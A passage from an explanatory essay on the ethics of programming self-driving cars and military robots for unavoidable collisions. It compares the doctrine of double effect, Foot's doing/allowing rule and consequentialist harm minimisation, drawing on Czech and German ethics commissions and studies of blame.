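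The result of such a proof depends on how the engineer describes the effects. If the engineer lists "the man's body stops the van" and "the man dies" as separate effects, the software can prove that his death is not a means and permit the van to hit him. If the engineer lists them as a single effect, the software will forbid the van from hitting him. This is the closeness problem again, and the logic provides no way to choose between the two descriptions.

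### Does a car that stays in its lane kill?

Černoch and Matušková see a problem with the swerve, because the car actively changes course and hits someone who was not in its way. This suggests that staying in the lane would allow two deaths, while swerving would cause one. If so, Foot's rule would forbid the swerve, as it forbids a passer-by from pulling the lever.

In their philosophical essay on self-driving vehicles, *Obava ze ztráty vlastního aktérství a absence morálního aktéra* ("Fear of losing one's own agency and the absence of a moral agent"), Kopecký and Jirout Košová also describe trolley dilemmas as a choice between an omission and an act, whether a person or a machine faces them.

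That description fits a passer-by at a switch better than it fits a moving car. On Černý's account, whoever starts or sustains the fatal sequence does the killing. When a car runs someone over, that sequence is the car's own motion. A car that stays in its lane therefore kills the two pedestrians, even if they stepped out so suddenly that nobody is to blame. The car is like Foot's tram driver, so her rule agrees with double effect about the swerve.

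Foot's rule and double effect seem to give different answers when the car is not the source of the danger. For example, an empty driverless car might be standing at a junction while a runaway lorry heads for five people. The car could block the lorry in time, but only by driving over a pedestrian on the way. Foot's rule forbids the rescue because the car would kill someone, whereas by staying put it would only allow five deaths. Double effect seems to permit the rescue, since the pedestrian's death does nothing to stop the lorry.

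This case parallels the poison gas case, and many people will find the permission hard to accept. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by never programming cars to rescue strangers from other vehicles. But that choice would leave five people to die even when the road to the lorry was clear.

### The missing moral agent

Kopecký and Jirout Košová think these dilemmas distract from a more serious obstacle. People who feel responsible for a situation want to control it, and if responsibility passes to someone else, they want it to be a real moral agent. In a self-driving car, the former driver becomes a passenger and no person takes the driver's place.

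Kopecký and Jirout Košová compare this with the first automatic lifts, which made people uneasy because they had no operator. Owners brought back an operator who did little more than press the button for the floor, and passengers used the lifts more willingly. They suggest that human operators could play a similar, temporary part in driverless public transport. They also recommend sharing or renting cars, because passengers who don't own the vehicle will feel less responsible for what it does. Responsibility would then fall on the company that owns and operates it.

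They cite two studies of how people assign blame. McManus and Rutchick found that people blamed the occupant most when he drove manually and least when the manufacturer had fully determined the software's behaviour. Bennett and colleagues found that the occupant's share of the blame fell as automation increased but never disappeared.

These findings concern whom people blame, who may not be the person whose intention matters under double effect. The public can blame an operator who can only press a button, but his intentions have no influence on whether the car swerves. Blaming him would be unfair, and it could draw attention away from the people who approved the rule. A company is a better candidate because it can inspect and change the software. However, Kopecký and Jirout Košová call it a *fictional* moral agent, and it is hard to say what such an agent intends beyond what its staff intend.

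### Trolley Pessimism

All of this assumes that trolley cases help us think about cars. In *Part front matter for Part I Autonomous Vehicles and Trolley Problems (2022)*, his introduction to the first part of *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, Černý calls the opposing view *Trolley Pessimism*. Some pessimists hold that trolley cases and real crashes have no relevant similarities. Others hold that the technical obstacles are insurmountable, so it may be impossible to program a car to follow ethical rules. Černý thinks many scholars, perhaps most, accept one of these views.

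There are good reasons to doubt the similarity. A passer-by at the switch has two options and knows the result of each. *According to Whose Morals?* points out that a car may have several manoeuvres available, and that speed, braking distance and road conditions make their results uncertain. The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, who later served on Černý's commission, told Černoch and Matušková that the problem was interesting but artificial, because such accidents are extremely rare.

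Uncertainty can change which option is better. Suppose a car has a 40 percent chance of killing each of two pedestrians if it stays in its lane, and a 90 percent chance of killing a third if it swerves. The expected number of deaths is 0.8 if it stays and 0.9 if it swerves, so swerving is slightly worse even though it endangers fewer people. Under a rule that only counts the people in each direction, the car would wrongly swerve.

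Double effect has always covered uncertain harms as well as certain ones. The doctor who gives opioids only risks hastening death, and the fourth condition lets us weigh that risk against the pain relief. The condition on means doesn't depend on certainty either. If the van has only an even chance of killing the man at the wall, it is still using him as a brake. The pessimists are right that we can't copy an answer from the tram case to the car case, but a principle tested on tram cases may still apply to both.

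Černý's own reply, in the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Autonomous vehicles ethically sound decisions in case of an accident*, is that trolley dilemmas help us to analyse situations in which every manoeuvre a car could make means hitting another vehicle, a pedestrian or an animal. He says they also help us to map the ways in which autonomous technology might harm property, health or life. The rarity of such situations is a weak objection, since designers also prepare for other rare failures. Wiedermann himself expected cars to face ethical dilemmas in ordinary but unpredictable situations, such as turning and overtaking.

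The technical objection is harder to answer. According to the Hungarian study, a car that learns from data probably could not master a command such as "never intentionally kill an innocent person", and rigid rules would ignore the circumstances of a case. Černý's commission also says that its ethical recommendations may conflict and cannot be applied mechanically.

An experiment by Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, shows how even a simple rule can fail. Černoch and Matušková describe how he programmed a robot to stop another robot, which stood in for a human, from falling into a virtual hole. It succeeded until the researchers added a second "human". The robot then often saved only one, and in 14 of 33 trials it spent so long choosing between them that it saved neither.

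Double effect would not have helped, because the robot could permissibly have saved either one. It needed a way to break the tie and stick to its choice, which is a much smaller problem than programming all of morality. Likewise, software could follow a ban on using bystanders to stop a vehicle without being able to settle every moral question. But it would have to recognise when a plan depends on hitting someone, which is difficult if a neural network produces the plan and nobody can tell why.

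Engineers can also reduce the number of such choices. The commission's annex describes a university campus where only driverless buses run between departments at set times, and other vehicles have access outside those hours. A bus that travels slowly along a known route can usually avoid a collision by stopping.

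## Why does Černý reject purely consequentialist robots, and what does he concede?

The simplest rule for a machine in an unavoidable collision would be to cause as little harm as possible. Software that followed only this rule would not have to determine whether a plan uses someone as a means, which is one of the hardest parts of applying double effect. In his 2019 article, Černý objects on philosophical grounds to the theory behind such a rule, though all his examples there involve people rather than machines. The practical objections come mainly from the Karel Čapek Center.

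### The judge and the tyrant

Černý imagines how an act utilitarian would reason about two of Foot's cases: the judge who can stop a riot by having an innocent man executed, and the driver of the runaway tram. Both choose between one death and five. Since only the number of deaths matters to the utilitarian, he concludes that the judge should frame the man, just as the driver should turn the tram. Černý doesn't need a detailed theory of value, because almost everyone agrees that five lives outweigh one.

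Most people think the two cases are very different, since the judge commits an obvious injustice. A utilitarian could reply that real judges get found out, and that people who stop trusting the courts will riot again. But Černý's version rules out this reply, because after the court convicts the man, the town calms down and people go back to their lives.

The same reasoning would oblige us to torture one person when Foot's tyrant threatens to torture five. In a footnote, Černý compares the tyrant's threat with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller called Jim reaches a South American town where armed men are about to shoot twenty prisoners. The men's captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one prisoner himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. Williams thought that utilitarianism, as he understood it, implies that Jim should shoot.

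Jim's case is harder for a defender of double effect. The prisoner he shoots would have died anyway, so nobody is better off if he refuses. Double effect still seems to forbid the shooting, because the death is Jim's means of freeing the others. Many people who would never torture for the tyrant will hesitate to condemn Jim for shooting.

Utilitarians can also justify refusing the tyrant by appealing to consequences. Giving in shows that threats work, so a refusal may prevent more torture later. This applies especially to machines, because anyone who knew that a robot always minimised harm could control it by threatening something worse. But the argument works only if the refusal can affect future threats. If the tyrant is about to die and nobody will ever hear of the threat, the utilitarian has to torture.

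### Can we trust these reactions?

The argument relies on our intuitions about the judge and the tyrant. Černý acknowledges that some utilitarians, including Peter Singer, don't accept intuitions as a starting point or a test for ethics. He replies that most utilitarians today take intuitions seriously and try to make their theories fit them. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Singer is wrong to reject them.

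Some evidence supports Singer. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer 2025), a review of Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on self-driving cars, describes a survey by Bigman and Gray about whom a car should spare. When people had to favour one side, 79.7 percent preferred to save those of high social status, but only 12.7 percent did when they could also choose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks Paulo and Kirchmair misread the survey's result about numbers of lives. On Hölzer's reading, 81.6 percent chose equal treatment and only 17.9 percent still wanted the car to save more people.

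Hölzer points out that Thomson eventually gave up her judgement that a passer-by may turn the tram. This is awkward for Černý, who used that judgement against Foot.

This does little to weaken the verdict on the judge. Someone can be unsure about the lever, or give different answers to differently worded surveys, and still be certain that a court must not execute a man it knows to be innocent. Černý's objection to utilitarianism depends only on the verdict about the judge, but his case for preferring double effect to Foot's duties also depends on the verdict about the lever.

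### A car that adds up harm

The Karel Čapek Center's *Etická pravidla regulace AI* ("Ethical rules for the regulation of AI"), from about 2019, considers how a machine could apply consequentialism. The document names no author, so its claims belong to the Center and we can't treat them as Černý's own words. It describes a car that deals with a possible collision in five steps:

1. The car lists its options, such as turning left, turning right, driving on, or braking hard in a straight line.
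2. It predicts the consequences of each option.
3. It estimates the total harm in those consequences.
4. It identifies the option with the least harm.
5. It carries out that option.

The third step needs a common scale. The Center distinguishes harm to property, health and life, and says that the software must compare harms within and across these categories. Suppose one manoeuvre will break a cyclist's leg and another has a 5 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. Somebody has to choose how many times worse a death is than a broken leg. If the number is more than twenty, the car should hit the cyclist, and if it is less, the car should take the risk with the pedestrian.

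The problem is worse for machines that are meant to do good as well as avoid harm. The Center argues that nobody can put consequentialism into practice without agreement on whether these machines should maximise happiness, pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Even with agreement, a machine would have to measure how much happiness an action had produced. The Center concludes that consequentialism isn't suitable for regulating AI in general.

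But the Center's own proposal has a similar problem. The Center prefers rules based on five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, fairness and transparency. Beneficence requires AI to contribute actively to people's welfare, so anyone who applies it also has to decide what welfare is. The Center also admits that consequentialism has the advantage of a single rule, which cannot conflict with others. Its example is a medical robot that must respect patients' wishes and must not kill. If a patient whose pain nobody can relieve keeps asking to die, the robot cannot follow both rules.

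The Center also describes a second kind of consequentialism, which compares general norms by their effects on society and then evaluates each act by the best norms. This suits machines rather well, since software already consists of general rules, and it might forbid judges to frame innocent people. Utility would still be hard to measure, but people could compare the norms slowly and in advance instead of leaving it to a car in a fraction of a second, an advantage the Center doesn't discuss.

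### The robot that may not take organs

In another of the Center's examples, a medical robot could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five dying patients. This would maximise utility. But a robot that follows deontological rules first classifies the act. Killing an innocent human being is murder, which is impermissible in all circumstances, so the robot does not kill the healthy person.

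This gives the right answer about the organs, but the same classification would leave some cars with no permissible option. A car that must either stay in its lane and hit two pedestrians or swerve and hit a third will kill an innocent person either way. If both acts are murder, both are forbidden. The norm has to distinguish killing someone as a means from killing someone as a side effect. Double effect makes that distinction, but the Center doesn't mention it.

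The Center concedes that harm minimisation will very probably have a place in vehicle software, within certain limits, because a car in an emergency has only a few options and its designers can define utility narrowly as the avoidance of harm. It expects the eventual rules for distributing harm to combine its five principles with consequentialist considerations.

The software could first rule out every manoeuvre that uses someone as a means, and then choose the least harmful of the rest. Or it could count using someone as a harm with a very high score and add it to the total. The second design would behave like the first in most crashes, but it wouldn't actually prohibit using people, so with enough lives at stake it would kill the healthy person for organs.

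### Less harm than human drivers

The Czech ethics commission that Černý chaired also used both kinds of reasoning. Its full report, *Etická doporučení pro provoz propojených a autonomních vozidel* (2021) ("Ethical recommendations for the operation of connected and autonomous vehicles"), prohibits intentional harm but doesn't rank any of its seven principles first. When principles conflict, people have to weigh them case by case.

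Consequences do decide whether to allow the vehicles at all. The commission finds them acceptable only if they will clearly cause less overall harm than human drivers, especially to life and health. It adds that economic gains cannot justify more dangerous roads. A fleet that used bystanders to stop runaway vehicles might reduce total deaths and so pass this test, but it would still violate the separate ban on intentional harm.

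Harm can also be distributed unfairly even when the total falls. Hölzer warns that automation could reduce the number of accidents while shifting the danger from people inside vehicles to people outside them. For example, annual traffic deaths in a city might fall from 100 to 60 while cyclist deaths rise from 10 to 20. The commission partly anticipates this by asking for particular attention to pedestrians and cyclists, and by saying that benefits to one group must not involve discrimination against another.

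The commission states that in collisions, human life and health are always worth more than property. This settles one of the comparisons that the Center's car would have to make, but applied strictly, it would require a car to wreck a row of parked vehicles to spare a pedestrian a tiny risk of a bruise. The ethical and legal recommendations contain no rule about which person should bear a harm. The legal part mentions a car that "sacrifices" its occupants for the safety of others, but only to show that a deliberate setting can cause harm without any defect. The commission doesn't say whether a manufacturer may choose that setting.

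Instead, the commission says that collision dilemmas usually have no clearly acceptable solution, and recommends seeking a *reflective equilibrium* by adjusting moral theories and intuitions to each other until they fit together. It wants researchers to survey Czech intuitions at least every three years, but treats the results as data that may mislead. A first survey in 2019 found that Czechs do not differ fundamentally from people elsewhere, and that some might reject certain rules for distributing harm. The commission hopes to find solutions that are socially acceptable and economically advantageous to the parties involved. The economic aim is odd, given how firmly the commission puts life and health above profit.

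### Robots in war

Černý relies most heavily on consequences in his 2023 paper on lethal military robots. He describes the reasons he discusses as primarily consequentialist and says a full treatment would need a book, so the paper doesn't commit him to the view that only consequences matter. He thinks an international ban would be unrealistic because states won't give up such useful weapons.

Černý supports using the robots partly because fewer soldiers would die, suffer injuries or come home with post-traumatic stress. The robots might also wound enemy soldiers where human troops would kill them, since a just war doesn't require the enemy's death. His other main reason is that robots, which would feel no anger, grief or desire for revenge, could follow the rules of war more consistently. He cites an American military survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which 10 percent said they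 had mistreated civilians or damaged their property. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that they should treat civilians with respect.

In the same survey, more than a third of the soldiers accepted torture if it could save lives or produce important information. Černý finds the results alarming. These soldiers reason as the tyrant wants us to. He values robots partly because they would keep to rules that people break for the sake of good consequences.

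But he also writes that the purpose of just war ethics is to minimise harm to human life and health. This is hard to reconcile with his 2019 article, in which he holds that intended attacks on civilians are always wrong. If the rules exist only to reduce harm, it is unclear why an army should obey them when an attack on civilians would shorten the war and save lives overall. Černý could say that armies do less harm if they never make exceptions, but that would be a consequentialist defence of the rule.

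Černý considers several objections, including that robots with poor training data might mistake civilians for soldiers and that an enemy might hack the robots or alter their camera images. He replies that these are risks, not disadvantages, and that engineers can learn from them what to guard against. The distinction doesn't help much in a consequentialist argument, because consequentialists have to weigh a risk by its size and probability.

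Černý takes more seriously the objection that robots might start an arms race, or make wars easier to begin because the public objects less when fewer soldiers die. If robots halved the deaths in each war but wars became three times as common, total deaths would rise by half. Černý concedes that such effects could outweigh the benefits, but answers that these fears will not stop states from developing the weapons. His answer gives a reason to doubt that a ban would work, but it doesn't show that the robots would do more good than harm.

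### The age of the victims

The commission and the 2023 paper mostly use consequences to judge a whole technology. Using them to choose between two people is more controversial. In Černoch and Matušková's example, a car can avoid either an elderly woman or a small child, which raises the question of age. Černý called this an unsolved conflict in 2018.

He returned to it in his chapter *Autonomous Vehicles, the Badness of Death, and Discrimination* (2022). He defines direct discrimination using standard cases and defends the *deprivation account*, on which death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had. He concludes that if each of two trajectories would kill one person, a car that chose between them based on the two people's ages would not be discriminating directly.

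The deprivation account suggests why age might be relevant. The child may lose seventy years and the woman ten, so a car that spares the child prevents the greater loss. But Černý concludes only that the choice isn't direct discrimination. It could still be wrong for another reason, such as making old people less safe whenever they go out. The account also makes it hard to consider age alone, since a serious illness can shorten someone's future just as much.

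Very small differences in outcome are also a problem for consequentialism. In his writing on euthanasia, Černý found it repugnant that we might have to kill one child, instead of letting another die, for the sake of one unit of pleasure. That argument depended on the difference between killing and letting die. A moving car kills someone whichever way it goes, so Černý can't use the same argument to object if it hits a 71-year-old to spare a 70-year-old.

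For now the question is partly theoretical because, as Hölzer reports, current systems cannot reliably detect age or always tell how many people are in front of them.

### The German rules

Černý's chapter defends distinguishing between people by their personal characteristics in unavoidable accidents, which Germany forbids. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport minister prohibited any distinction by age, sex or physical condition in such accidents, and the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 made this prohibition law. The act requires a vehicle's accident-avoidance system to reduce harm and to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid harm to human life altogether, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

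The German commission found it harder to decide whether the number of victims should count. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Its members could not agree on the reasons. One argument was that nobody knows before a crash who the victim will be, so a program that lowers the risk equally for everyone is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it later kills.

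Another argument came from a Federal Constitutional Court ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. This principle resembles double effect but goes further. Double effect doesn't clearly forbid shooting down the aircraft, because doing so would protect people on the ground just as well if there were no passengers on board, and so doesn't use the passengers as a means.

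The 2021 act left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another, but it doesn't require cars to save the larger group either. A 2022 decree added that a car may not put its occupants' safety above other people's, but it did not settle whether the number of people at risk should count.

### What may a machine count?

Combining rules with consequences does not in itself make Černý's view inconsistent, because double effect already includes a proportionality condition. He can let a car compare harms once it has ruled out every plan that uses someone as a means.

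However, the result depends on how Černý words the fourth condition of double effect. In his dissertation, the good effect must outweigh the bad one. If swerving would kill one pedestrian but save two, it passes this test, while staying in the lane fails because it would save one person and kill two. The car must therefore swerve, as a harm-minimising car would.

With one pedestrian on each side, the condition would forbid everything the car could do, since one life doesn't outweigh another. Age could break the tie, but then the car would be obliged to hit the older person, which is a much stronger conclusion than Černý's chapter reaches.

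The wording in the 2019 article avoids this because it asks only for a serious and proportionate reason. Saving a life is a serious reason even if another person dies as a result, so the car may go either way, and its designers could choose a rule that ignores age. They might also have good reasons not to swerve towards the smaller group. Hölzer argues that cars should brake by default and not try to evade. A car that can't count people reliably may also swerve into the larger group by mistake. But a car that only brakes will sometimes kill two people where it could have killed one, and its designers will find that harder to justify as its sensors improve.
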